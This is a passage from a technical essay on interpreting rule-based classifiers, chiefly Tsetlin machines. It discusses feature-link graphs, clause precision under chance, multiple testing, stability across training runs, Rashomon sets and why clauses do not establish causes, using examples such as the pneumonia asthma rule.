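Sirocchi and Verda keep pairs of features instead. They draw each feature as a point and link two features if they matter in the same rules. The method first calculates how relevant each feature is to each rule. It removes the rule's conditions on that feature, measures how much the rule's error (the share of the other class on which it fires) rises, and multiplies the rise by the rule's recall. With p for this relevance and q for the relevance of the whole rule, which is recall × (1 − error), the strength of the link between features i and j is

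link(i, j) = 1 − (1 − p₁ᵢ p₁ⱼ q₁)(1 − p₂ᵢ p₂ⱼ q₂) …

with one bracket for each rule. A single rule in which both features matter a lot is enough for a strong link. Each feature also has a link to itself, which captures what it contributes alone. The links are then rescaled to add up to 100, and a feature's importance is the sum of its links.

Sirocchi and Verda tested the method on artificial data with eight features. In some datasets, each relevant feature could predict the class alone. In others, the class depended on whether most of the relevant features were above a threshold. A standard importance score for decision trees separated relevant from irrelevant features but looked the same for both kinds of dataset. The graph put most of the weight on self-links when each relevant feature was enough alone, and on links between features when the class depended on most of them.

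Four rule learners trained on medical records to predict diabetes all gave glucose the highest importance. The graphs showed differences in how they combined it with other features, which a ranking of single features would have hidden. A decision tree combined glucose mainly with age and body-mass index, while RIPPER, an older rule learner, relied more on its combination with the number of pregnancies.

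However, the graph gives more weight to broad rules. For the positive clauses of the six-clause model, before rescaling, "reaction" has a self-link of about 0.23 because of C2. "Infection" has a self-link of about 0.018 because of C4, even though C4 is hardly any evidence of an allergy. The link between "rash" and "penicillin" is at most 0.0014, although C1 is right on 38 of its 40 notes. C1's low recall enters the product three times, so the link for the most useful combination in the model is close to zero.

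Showing only pairs also loses the details of larger combinations. A triangle can come from one rule with three features or from three rules with two features each. Because the points are features rather than literals, the graph would link x and y for both Models A and B above. It would correctly show that the two words interact, but it couldn't distinguish the two models, even though they disagree on every input.

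### Class images

For image models the clauses themselves are hard to read, so a pooled picture is especially useful. A convolutional Tsetlin machine looks at an image through a small window, and a clause fires if it matches the window's contents at any position. Some literals refer to the position, which lets a clause apply only to part of the image. Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, combine such clauses into one image per class:

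1. During training, count how often each clause fires at each position.
2. Take a clause that votes for the class and place its small pattern at every position that its literals allow, weighting each position by these counts.
3. Multiply the result by the clause's weight and add it to the results for the other positive clauses.
4. Subtract the part that comes from negated literals from the part that comes from plain ones.
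5. Rescale the image so that the strongest positive value is 1 and the strongest negative value is −1.

The image is approximate, as the paper acknowledges, because a clause may match at many positions and the method can only spread its pattern over them. The image also leaves out the negative clauses entirely. The paper defends pooling by arguing that individual clauses can't explain a prediction without their interactions, but adding up patterns doesn't show those interactions either.

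With 2,500 clauses, the machine classified 98.5% of handwritten digits correctly, and its class images look like digits. With 25,000 clauses, it recognized seven attributes of faces nearly as well as a standard neural network (an F1 score of 86.6% versus 88.1%). Its images for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" were nearly the same, reflecting that the two labels tend to occur together in the data. A list of a dozen three-by-three pixel patterns would not have revealed this.

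Step 5 gives every class a value of 1 somewhere, however weak its clauses are, so brightness can't be compared between the images of different classes.

### "Greene", "fez" and other odd words

In their loss-guided study, Shende and colleagues applied a similar method to text, this time including the negative clauses. For each word, they added up the weights of the positive clauses that require it and subtracted the weights of those that require its absence. They did the same for the negative clauses, subtracted the second total from the first, rescaled the results and averaged them over ten training runs.

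The table compares standard training with their new method, for a selection of words from film reviews. Positive scores count towards a good review.

| Word or phrase | Standard training | New loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| greene | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| fez | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 10 10 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| wonderfully | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| kathy long | −0.76 | −0.30 |
| wayans | −0.74 | −0.43 |
| worst | −0.35 | −0.71 |
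| awful | −0.24 | −0.70 |

Under standard training, "greene" counts twice as much as "wonderfully" towards a good review, and "wayans" counts three times as much as "awful" towards a bad one. The new method reverses both rankings. Its strongest positive phrase is "10 10", presumably "10/10" with the punctuation removed. Neutral words such as "story" score almost zero under both methods.

The odd scores are probably a sign of overfitting. Under standard training, the model soon classified every training review correctly, but only 85.5% of new ones. Names are useful for memorizing particular reviews. The new method overfitted less and reached 88.6%, so in this case the model with the more sensible scores was also more accurate.

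But "greene" can score high while deciding few reviews, because the score adds up clause weights without counting how often the clauses fire. A high score can come from positive clauses that require "greene", which fire only on reviews that contain the name. It can also come from negative clauses that require its absence, but nearly every review meets that condition, so it rarely changes anything. Multiplying each weight by the number of firings, as vote share does, would deal with the first case. The second would require removing the literal and checking what changes.

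The results for news articles were even stranger. Under standard training, the strongest word for science and technology was "nasdaq", while "nasa" counted against it. "Phone" and "device" were important for sport, and "coach" barely mattered. The new training methods corrected these results, giving "nasa" the highest score for science and "coach" the highest for sport. Yet accuracy rose only from 88.9% to between 89.7% and 90.4%.

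Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with such a large change in the picture. The original model may have used odd evidence and compensated with thousands of other clauses, or the pooling may have misrepresented the model. Shende and colleagues judged the pictures by inspection, which can't show which explanation is right. A simple test would be to add up the word scores in each article for every class, choose the class with the highest total, and count how often it matches the model's prediction.

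A model's top words can look sensible even when it classifies poorly. On a dataset of online comments labelled with 28 emotions, the top words for grief were "die", "mourn" and "RIP" under all three training methods. But two of the three models had an F1 score of 0.00 for grief, so they never correctly identified it, and the third scored 0.05. For pride, "proud" was the top word under all three methods, while F1 ranged from 0.00 to 0.32.

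Grief makes up only 0.18% of the examples. Its clauses may contain the right words but have too little weight to bring the vote sum above zero. Rescaling would hide this because it stretches every class to the same maximum, so a pooled picture should include the recall of the class it describes.

### Rules extracted from another kind of model

Every clause in a list of Tsetlin clauses votes in the model, and the full list reproduces every prediction, so a shorter list loses fidelity only through the clauses it leaves out. Rules extracted from a neural network are a separate description of the model. They can be short and still cover every case, but they may describe the network incorrectly.

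*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) extracts rules from a simple type of graph network. In one task, the network assigns scientific papers to subject areas. For each area, it adds up weighted words from the paper and from papers up to two citation links away, then picks the area with the highest total.

The extraction has three steps. For each paper, the method finds a minimal sufficient reason for the network's prediction, which is a set of words in particular papers that fixes the class even if other words that are present are removed. It then replaces the particular papers with distances to get yes/no features such as "this word is in the reason, in some paper one link away". Finally, it trains a decision tree on these features to predict the network's output, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

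| Dataset | Fidelity | Rules | Papers covered by the ten broadest rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora (2,708 papers) | 90.7% | 77 | 79.8% |
| Citeseer (3,327 papers) | 83.5% | 72 | 85.5% |
| PubMed (19,717 papers) | 99.9% | 31 | 98.8% |

These figures are excellent for so few rules. An earlier method, LogicXGNN, needed 318 rules on Cora for a fidelity of 78.6%, and 153 on PubMed for 69.7%. Ten rules that cover 98.8% of PubMed are also close to what a reader hopes for from a short list. The rules can't conflict with each other because they are paths through one tree.

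Fidelity measures agreement with the network, whether or not the network is right. On Cora, the network's accuracy was 74.4%, so rules that reproduce 90.7% of its predictions also reproduce many of its mistakes.

A more serious problem is that a condition such as "this word is one link away" is true only if the word is part of the reason for the network's prediction. The condition can be false even when a neighbouring paper contains the word. To apply a rule to a new paper, one must first run the network, which already gives the prediction, and then compute the reason for it.

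The fidelity figures are probably flattering, because the method looks for a reason for the class that the network chose, and the words it finds therefore already carry information about the answer. This gives the tree an easier task than one that sees only the papers. On PubMed, the reasons contain 629 pairs of a word and a paper on average, which the 31 short rules don't show. The rules are best read as a summary of the network's explanations, not as instructions that a person could follow in place of the network.

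One could translate a Tsetlin machine in the same way, by training a small tree on its predictions. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another would then apply, and the reader would lose the guarantee that each rule is part of the model. A very small model can be translated exactly. For the six-clause model, the four minimal sufficient reasons for a flag reproduce the predictions on all 32 combinations of words.

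## Are the top clauses real patterns or lucky ones?

A ranking by precision favours clauses that seldom fire, because a short record can easily be perfect by luck. Suppose a model has 1,000 clauses that each fire on ten labelled examples and would each be right 70% of the time in the long run. The probability that a given clause is right all ten times is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. If the clauses are independent, about 28 will have a measured precision of 1.00. A list of the twelve most precise clauses would then contain only perfect scores, although those twelve are no better than the rest.

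Lucky clauses can also rank above better ones. A clause that is right 95% of the time and fires on 40 notes has a 13% chance of being right on all 40. In the other 87% of cases, all 28 lucky clauses rank above it.

When clauses differ in quality, a perfect score is still evidence that a clause is one of the better ones. If 900 of the clauses are right 70% of the time and the other 100 are right 95% of the time, about 85 will score ten out of ten, and about 60 of these will come from the 95% group. The average true precision of the 85 is about 0.88, so their scores of 1.00 are about 0.12 too high. Picking clauses for their high scores causes this overestimate, even though every count is correct.

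### What can six firings show?

An interval shows how much a short record leaves open. For a clause that is right on a share p of its n firings, the 95% Wilson interval runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a perfect record, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84).

| Clause | Record | Precision | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C3: rash AND reaction AND not fever | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.00 |
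| C1: rash AND penicillin | 38 of 40 | 0.95 | 0.83–0.99 |
| C2: reaction | 150 of 300 | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 |
| C4: not infection | 161 of 700 | 0.23 | 0.20–0.26 |

C3's interval contains C1's, so we can't tell from the data which of the two is more precise. A clause with a true precision of 0.95 would be right six times out of six in 74% of samples, and even one with a true precision of 0.70 would be in 12%. C1 and C3 are both clearly more precise than C2.

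Ranking by the lower limit is a simple way to penalize clauses that have fired only a few times. It puts C1 first and C3 second. A clause with no errors must fire 73 times before its lower limit reaches 0.95.

These intervals assume that someone chose the clause before looking at its record. Each of the 28 lucky clauses has a record of ten out of ten, so its interval starts at 0.72. Their true precision is 0.70, so all 28 intervals miss it. The intervals are useful for comparing C1 with C3, but they are too high for a clause picked for having the best record among thousands.

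### Fresh data and cautious estimates

The most reliable remedy is to recount the chosen clauses on examples used in neither training nor ranking. On ten fresh examples each, the 28 lucky clauses would average seven correct, and probably only one would be perfect again. Held-out data used for ranking can't also serve as this check, so a careful listing needs two batches of held-out notes, one to choose the clauses and another to calculate the printed figures.

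The drawback of splitting the notes is that each clause has smaller counts. If the hospital splits its 1,000 notes in half, C1 fires on about 20 notes in each half and C3 on about three.

Obregon measured how far a rule's training precision can exceed its precision on held-out cases. RuleCOSI+ condenses an ensemble of decision trees into a short decision list and reports each rule's training precision as a probability. On 23 datasets, more than 70% of its rules had a reported probability of exactly 1. Among rules that applied to between one and nine held-out cases, the reported probability exceeded the held-out precision by an average of 0.19 for random forests and 0.21 for boosted trees. The gap was smaller for rules that applied to more cases.

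One of Obregon's examples uses records of 90 patients who had warts frozen off. One rule predicts success for patients aged 50 or under who received treatment within about eight months. It was right for all 33 training patients it covered, but for only six of seven held-out patients. Another rule was right for all 22 training patients it covered, but for only six of eight held-out patients. All six main rules had a stated probability of 1, and together they were right for 14 of the 17 held-out patients they classified. This is one small test set, chosen to illustrate the method, but a rule listed with 33 correct predictions out of 33 would look very convincing.

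Obregon's own method, RCProb, replaces the training precision with a weighted average of two more cautious estimates. The first is an m-estimate, which moves the rule's observed precision towards the probability that the original trees give for similar cases. The second treats each condition in the rule as separate evidence, counted over all the training data. The second estimate has weight N / (N + 50), where N is the number of training cases the rule covers, so the estimate for a rare rule depends mostly on the first. For a rule that covers six cases, the first estimate has 89% of the weight.

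RCProb also uses smoothed estimates while it searches for rules, which gives lucky candidates less of an advantage. None of its rules assigned a probability of exactly 1. The median reduction in log-loss was 72% for random forests and 63% for boosted trees. RCProb also produced about 39% fewer rules, with no detectable change in classification performance. However, the gap for rules with one to nine held-out cases fell only to 0.13, so the method reduces overconfidence in rare rules but doesn't remove it.

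Obregon suggests that selecting rules by their training precision causes much of the problem, but the experiments don't separate this from other causes. Part of RCProb's advantage also disappears when there is spare data to correct RuleCOSI+'s probabilities. On six datasets, a single correction factor fitted on separate examples cut RuleCOSI+'s average log-loss for random forests from 1.14 to 0.29. RCProb reached 0.25 without the separate examples.

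Cautious estimates don't account for how many patterns a program has searched, a more basic limit that Webb (2007) points out in *Discovering Significant Patterns*. C3's m-estimate would be the same whether C3 was one of six candidates or the best of six million.

### Testing many clauses at once

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. At the usual 5% level, a meaningless pattern passes a single test at most one time in 20. With n independent tests of meaningless patterns, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 tests and 99% for 100. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) defines a false discovery as a pattern that occurs in the sample but doesn't hold in the wider population.

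Webb demonstrated the danger with random data. Each of 100 datasets had 10,000 records and 100 independent yes/no variables, so every rule linking the variables was false. Ordinary rule discovery still found 1,000 rules in every dataset, the most the settings allowed. Some had a precision as high as 0.62 where the true value was 0.50. Adding a significance test at the 5% level didn't help, because the software could still find 1,000 rules that passed.

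Webb then tried two corrections. Direct adjustment divides the 5% threshold by the number of rules the program could have found, which was about 12 billion here. The holdout approach finds rules in one half of the data and tests them on the other half, so the correction depends only on the number of rules tested there. With either correction, the program accepted no rules in any of the 100 datasets.

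For the allergy model, testing on held-out data sets a much looser limit than direct adjustment. Each of the model's five words can be required, forbidden or left out of a clause, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible clauses. Direct adjustment therefore sets the limit at 0.05/242, or about 0.0002. Six notes drawn at random from the 1,000 would all be allergy notes with probability 0.00006, so C3 passes. If the notes are held-out data and the hospital tests only the model's six clauses, the limit is 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

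With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10²³⁸⁶ possible clauses. No clause could do well enough on 1,000 notes to pass a test adjusted for that number, so direct adjustment requires restricting the search to short clauses. The holdout approach is more practical for clauses from a trained Tsetlin machine.

When clauses are selected and tested on the same data, the correction must count every candidate they were selected from. Picking the best twelve of 10,000 clauses and correcting for only twelve tests would be a mistake, because the best of so many clauses can score well by chance. Correcting for twelve is fine if the tests use new data.

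#### Does every condition contribute?

A clause can pass a test against the base rate even if some of its literals are irrelevant. In Webb's example, people who buy tea are more likely to buy coffee. If footwear has nothing to do with either, people who buy tea and footwear are also more likely to buy coffee, so "tea AND footwear" looks like a separate pattern. To rule out such clauses, Webb requires a rule to be significantly more precise than its shorter versions.

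C3 fails this stricter test when compared with C2, "reaction". The probability that six notes drawn at random from C2's 300 would all be allergy notes is 0.015, above the limit of 0.008 for six clauses. So C3 indicates an allergy, but its record isn't enough to show that adding "rash" and "not fever" improves on "reaction" alone. "Not fever" looks especially doubtful, because the ten notes C1 shares with C2 all contain "rash" and "reaction" and are all allergy notes, with or without fever.

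A statistically significant clause may still be nearly useless. Allergy notes make up 23% of the notes on which C4 fires and 13% of the rest. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand samples of this size.

#### The price of strict tests

Webb found that most rules discovered in real data failed the corrected tests. For records of insurance policyholders, the software listed more than 100,000 rules with up to four conditions, even after removing those with redundant conditions. The most powerful of the corrected procedures accepted 78.

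A true rule can fail such a test. In another experiment, Webb planted 40 true rules in artificial data and found fewer of them with either correction when the search also allowed longer rules, all of which were false. The holdout approach leaves only half the data for discovery, while direct adjustment requires extremely strong evidence. In *Layered Critical Values*, Webb (2008) recovered some of the lost patterns by setting different significance thresholds for different parts of the search space.

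False discoveries also tend to come in groups. Of the 24,500 corrected runs in the experiment with 40 true rules, only 124 produced any false discoveries, but those runs averaged 2.4 each. Webb attributes this to rules that share conditions, so when one passes by luck, similar rules often do too. A Tsetlin machine with two dozen versions of one clause has the same weakness, so their agreement does not amount to two dozen independent confirmations.

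### Would another training run find the same clauses?

Even a clause that reflects a real pattern may be only one of several ways to express it. Tsetlin machine training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data with different random seeds can produce different clauses.

Zhang, Jiao and Granmo (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*, worked out when the result is unique. A machine has converged when its automata no longer change. Their proofs use only positive clauses and assume that training can go on forever and that every combination of inputs keeps occurring. The results below are for two features and correct labels.

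| Pattern to learn | Possible final clauses |
| --- | --- |
| AND: both are true | x1 AND x2 |
| XOR: exactly one is true | x1 AND NOT x2; NOT x1 AND x2 |
| OR: at least one is true | several different sets |

For XOR, a clause can't remain just "x1", because it fires wrongly when both features are true and Type II feedback then adds "NOT x2".

OR is different because it is true whenever x1 is true, so the clause "x1" is never wrong. That clause covers two of the three sub-patterns, x1 without x2 and both together. With two clauses and a voting target T of 1, the machine can stop at "x1" and "x2", or at "x1" and "NOT x1 AND x2". Both sets give the right answer on every input. Without the target, the clauses would keep changing. T can be at most half the number of clauses if every sub-pattern is to reach T votes.

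A listing would make the two OR machines look different. If the four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common, "x2" has a coverage of 0.50 and "NOT x1 AND x2" has 0.25, although both are always right. A clause's coverage can depend on when training happened to stop.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a machine trained on randomly mislabelled examples never converges for any of the three patterns, because identical inputs with opposite labels keep pushing the automata in both directions. In their experiments, the machine still learned the patterns efficiently, as in the earlier demonstration with 40% wrong labels. Real medical notes probably resemble this case even when they are labelled correctly, because two notes with the same words can describe one patient with an allergy and another without. If so, a little more training could change some of the clauses learned from them.

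Irrelevant features don't prevent convergence to the right answers, but they can remain in the clauses. One group of clauses may include an irrelevant literal and another group its negation, so their effects cancel in the vote. These extra literals also create lucky clauses. Suppose an irrelevant word splits C1's 40 notes evenly between two longer clauses. C1's two errors will fall in the same half about 49% of the time, leaving the other clause correct on all 20 of its notes. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the length or number of clauses when readability matters. They extend the convergence results to any number of features, with a limit on T that depends on how many groups of overlapping sub-patterns the data contain.

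### Measuring the stability of a list

To see how much a list depends on chance, one can train several models and compare their top k clauses. Two common measures are

- Jaccard overlap = clauses in both lists / clauses in either list
- Dice overlap = 2 × clauses in both lists / total length of the two lists.

If two lists of twelve clauses share six, their Jaccard overlap is 6/18, or 0.33, and their Dice overlap is 12/24, or 0.50. Overlap figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

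*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) compared rules from eight training seeds on two simulated control tasks, where each rule recommends an action. For balancing a pole on a cart, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.56, and 38 conditions appeared in all eight rule sets with the same action each time. For swinging up a two-part arm, the average was 0.096, and only two conditions appeared in all eight sets, both with actions that varied between sets. The pole-balancing rules thus had a recognizable common core, but a list from a single run of the arm task would have been a poor guide to the next run.

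Comparing clauses word for word can make models seem more different than they are. Suppose a second allergy model has "rash AND penicillin AND not reaction" in place of C1 and is otherwise identical. If we list C2 and C1 for the first model, and C2 and the new clause for the second, the lists share one of three distinct clauses, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. But both lists cover the same 330 notes, and the two models give the same predictions on all 32 combinations of words. The new clause fires on 30 notes instead of 40 and is right on 28, so its precision is 0.93 instead of 0.95.

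A better comparison therefore includes the Jaccard overlap of the examples that the lists cover, which is 1 here. It needs a baseline, because broad clauses overlap by chance. Two unrelated clauses have an expected overlap of about 0.54 if each fires on 70% of notes, but only about 0.02 if each fires on 4%.

The ranking can also be unstable when the model stays the same. If the hospital counted the 1,000 clauses from the start of this section on two separate sets of notes, about 28 would be perfect on each set, but only about one would be perfect on both. It helps to repeat the count on new data before attributing the instability to the training seed.

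#### Choosing clauses because they recur

Stability selection trains models on many resampled versions of the data and keeps the rules that appear most often. Resampling is a stronger check than changing the seed, because runs on identical data can all pick up the same quirk. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) compared three ways of choosing nine short rules on five splits of a dataset about a galaxy.

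| Method | What it favours | Rules found in all five splits | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIRUS | rules that recur | 2 | 0.74 |
| RuleFit | accuracy | 0 | 0.85 |
| MOSS | both | 4 | 0.83 |

RuleFit's predictions were the most accurate, but its list of rules changed with every split. MOSS was only slightly less accurate, and its list was much more stable. It starts from the rules that recur in resampled data, then searches for sets that combine high recurrence with low error. The example uses a single dataset, but Liu and Mazumder report that MOSS outperformed existing rule ensembles on both accuracy and stability in wider tests.

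Recurrence is easy to underestimate when a pattern has several wordings. If half of the runs learn "urticaria" and the other half learn "hives", a cutoff of 60% would remove both. Grouping clauses that match nearly the same notes before counting them avoids this.

### Many rule sets can fit equally well

Different runs may also produce clauses that differ in more than wording. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect. Rudin used this as a reason to expect that at least one of them is simple. It is also a reason not to treat any one model's clauses as the only description of the data.

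Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) developed ways to list, count or sample such models in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*. Their rule sets predict the positive class when any rule fires. Each rule set's score is its error rate plus a penalty for every rule, and the Rashomon set contains every rule set scoring at or below a chosen limit. Even a slight increase in this limit can enlarge the Rashomon set enormously.

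Researchers studied two Rashomon sets on the COMPAS data about reoffending, one with 2,003 rule sets and the other with 1,409. They measured how often each feature appears across the rule sets, and how much a rule set's score worsens when they scramble the feature's values. A feature that matters in one rule set but rarely appears in the others is probably replaceable. Samples of 400 rule sets gave nearly the same results as all 2,003, so listing every good model may be unnecessary.

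The choice between such models can matter a lot to the people they classify. In one Rashomon set for the same data, two rule sets with similar accuracy differed sharply in how often they predicted reoffending for different racial groups. But the standard for "near-optimal" was loose, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 65%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time, so some of the variety came from rule sets that had learned very little.

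*Position* (2024) argues that studying a Rashomon set can reveal whether the data have one clear description or several divergent ones. Having several descriptions can be useful. Webb notes that of two equally good medical models, one might rely on a simple blood test and the other on an expensive MRI scan, and a learning program without cost data has no basis for choosing the cheaper one. Listing every good model is unrealistic for a machine with thousands of clauses. Training it with many seeds gives a sample of the alternatives, but the sample is biased because it contains only models that this training method tends to produce.

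## Does a clause say anything about causes?

C1 ("rash AND penicillin") is right on 38 of the 40 notes it fires on. A reader could take this to mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the model uses the pattern, that the pattern holds in the hospital's notes, or that a rash and penicillin together cause an allergy.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does C1 have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
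| The model uses the pattern | The clause's votes, and the predictions that change without it | Yes, though deleting C1 changes the prediction for only one combination of words |
| The pattern holds in the data | Counts on notes that played no part in training or ranking | Yes, if the 1,000 notes are fresh |
| The conditions bring about the outcome | An experiment, or past data plus assumptions about what influences what | No |

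A listing alone supports at most the first two claims, and one of these can be true without the other. For example, C3 has a perfect record in the data, but deleting it changes no prediction. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, therefore has two stages: it finds attributes that correlate with a label in the training data, then tests which of them the classifier relies on.

A causal reading of C1 gets the direction backwards, because the allergy causes the rash, and the rash leads the doctor to write the word. Deleting "rash" from Note A would change the model's output but not the patient's allergy. As Gao and colleagues put it, a Tsetlin machine learns correlations between features and labels.

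### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which mistaking a correlation for a cause could have killed people. Researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

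A less accurate rule learner, trained on the same kind of data, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

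*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives a later, slightly more cautious account. The team asked the doctors about the rule, and they said it was "probably" a true pattern and suggested that people with asthma also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The explanation came from medical judgement. Neither the rule nor any of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed included anything about intensive care.

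The researchers concluded that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also survive more often because they receive aggressive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could make that weight positive or set it to zero.

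The rule list had exposed only part of the problem. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model that adds up one curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that the cause was again early and aggressive care. Nobody had asked the doctors about chest pain before because the rule learner had produced no rule about it.

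A listing could easily have missed the asthma rule as well. About 89% of the patients in the reanalysed data survived, so a clause that predicts survival can't have a lift above 1.12. The minimum lift of 1.2 that suited the allergy model would have removed every such clause. Fresh data wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because new asthma patients would have received the same intensive care.

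Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what it is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would be right to use it.

### How an association can reverse

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 pneumonia patients, who were otherwise equally ill on arrival.

| Care | Survived, with asthma | Survived, without asthma |
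| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive | 171 of 180 (95%) | 194 of 200 (97%) |
| Ordinary | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1,408 of 1,600 (88%) |
| All patients | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | 1,602 of 1,800 (89%) |

The clause "asthma", as a vote for survival, has a precision of 0.925 against a base rate of 0.894. Yet asthma patients survive less often than other patients who receive the same kind of care. They survive more often overall because 90% of them receive intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. The insurer needs the overall figures in the bottom row, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know what happens without intensive care, and the middle row is the closest available estimate of that.

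Statisticians call this reversal the Yule–Simpson paradox. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *Specious rules*, give a condition that must hold before it can occur. Write d(A, B) for P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), which for a clause and its class is the weighted relative accuracy. A third variable Z can reverse the association only if

d(clause, class) ≤ d(Z, clause) × d(Z, class) / (P(Z) × P(not Z)).

In the table, the left side is about 0.003 and the right side about 0.006. If the hospital had assigned intensive care without regard to asthma, d(Z, clause) would be zero and no reversal could happen. A large surplus of correct firings is harder to reverse, because the third variable must then be strongly linked to both the clause and the class.

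Hämäläinen and Webb call a rule specious if its association disappears or reverses once another rule's condition is held fixed. They searched for the 1,000 strongest rules in each of eight datasets. In four datasets, more than 90% of these rules were specious, and in two, none were. Some of the specious rules were also redundant versions of better ones. The three datasets with few or no specious rules recorded which items occur together, such as products in a shopping basket. A bag of words has the same form, so specious rules may be less common in text, but this is a guess from three datasets.

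*From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining* (2015) notes that raising thresholds can't remove spurious rules. The asthma example shows why, since the association is as strong as it appears in the data and only its interpretation is wrong.

### What a causal claim requires

Holding a variable fixed isn't always right. In Hämäläinen and Webb's example, men receive a new treatment more often than women do, and they also recover more often. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 75% of the men and 25% of the women receive the treatment. Among men, 80% recover with it and 85% without it. Among women, 40% recover with it and 50% without it. Overall, 70% of treated patients recover and 59% of untreated ones, so the treatment looks good although it does harm in both groups.

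Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken (2020), in *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules*, estimate the effect of a rule by comparing like with like and then averaging over the whole population:

effect = average over z of [P(outcome | rule true, z) − P(outcome | rule false, z)].

Here z is the patient's sex. The effect is −5 percentage points for men and −10 for women, which averages to −7.5. The raw comparison gave +11.

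Sex influences who gets the treatment, so adjusting for it removes a distortion. But intensive care is partly a result of having asthma, so adjusting for it removes part of the real effect that asthma has on patients under current practice. The counts alone don't show which situation applies, so the analyst has to know which variable influences which.

Budhathoki and colleagues list what must be true before their formula gives a causal effect:

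- The outcome doesn't influence any of the conditions.
- The conditions don't influence the variables held fixed.
- The conditions don't influence each other.
- No unrecorded variable influences the conditions.

C1 fails because an allergy influences whether there is a rash. In general, the last requirement is the hardest to check because it concerns variables that nobody recorded.

Even a clause that meets all four doesn't specify one action. "Dose at most 3" is true at doses of 1 and 3, which may have different effects. Budhathoki and colleagues average the effects over the ways of making the rule true, weighting each way by how common it is in the data. A doctor who chose doses in different proportions could get a different result.

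Clauses can still suggest where to look for causes. *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025) uses a Tsetlin machine to narrow the search for a Bayesian network, a graph showing which variables depend directly on which others.

### Missing features and stand-ins

A feature may be relevant even if it is absent from a listing. Suppose "hives" and "urticaria" always occur in the same notes. A learner that adds one condition at a time will include only one of them, because adding the other wouldn't change which notes the clause matches. In a Tsetlin machine, Type I feedback tends to keep both words, because adding the second doesn't lower the clause's recall, but a cap on clause length can force out either one at random.

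Hämäläinen and Webb say that reporting one of two equivalent rules is enough, as long as the equivalence is reported too. Listings usually omit the equivalence. One way to recover it is to check which unlisted features match nearly the same examples as a listed one. Another is to remove the listed feature, retrain the classifier, and see what replaces it.

Budhathoki and colleagues dealt with such stand-ins in the *Titanic* passenger records. A passenger's title ("Mr", "Mrs") largely indicates their sex, and fare is related to class of travel. The researchers removed title and fare by hand because they judged that sex determines title and that fare determines class. Their top rule for survival was then "female AND first or second class", which covered 19% of passengers. About half of the women in third class died, compared with a tenth of those in the other two classes. If the researchers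 had removed sex and kept title, a rule about "Mrs" and "Miss" could have picked out nearly the same people.

This matters most when someone removes a feature to prevent discrimination. Blakely and Granmo trained their Tsetlin machine on the reoffending records without race as a feature, so race couldn't appear in its clauses. Its predictions could still differ by race through features correlated with race. The clauses alone can't show whether they do, so an auditor needs the race of at least a sample of people to compare how often each clause fires in each group.

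Removing asthma from the pneumonia data has the same weakness, since the remaining features include wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues list removal as a possible repair, but in a later account Caruana rejects it for asthma, chest pain and heart disease. He advises keeping such features, so that their influence stays visible, and then editing the model.

### Spurious words in film reviews

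Text classifiers also pick up stand-ins, such as the actors' names that scored highly in film reviews. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) call a word's link to a label genuine if one would expect the word, all else being equal, to help determine the label. By this test, the link is genuine for "enjoyable" and spurious for "spielberg", even if reviews of Spielberg's films are mostly good. In their example, the actor's name "seagal" had a larger weight than "failure".

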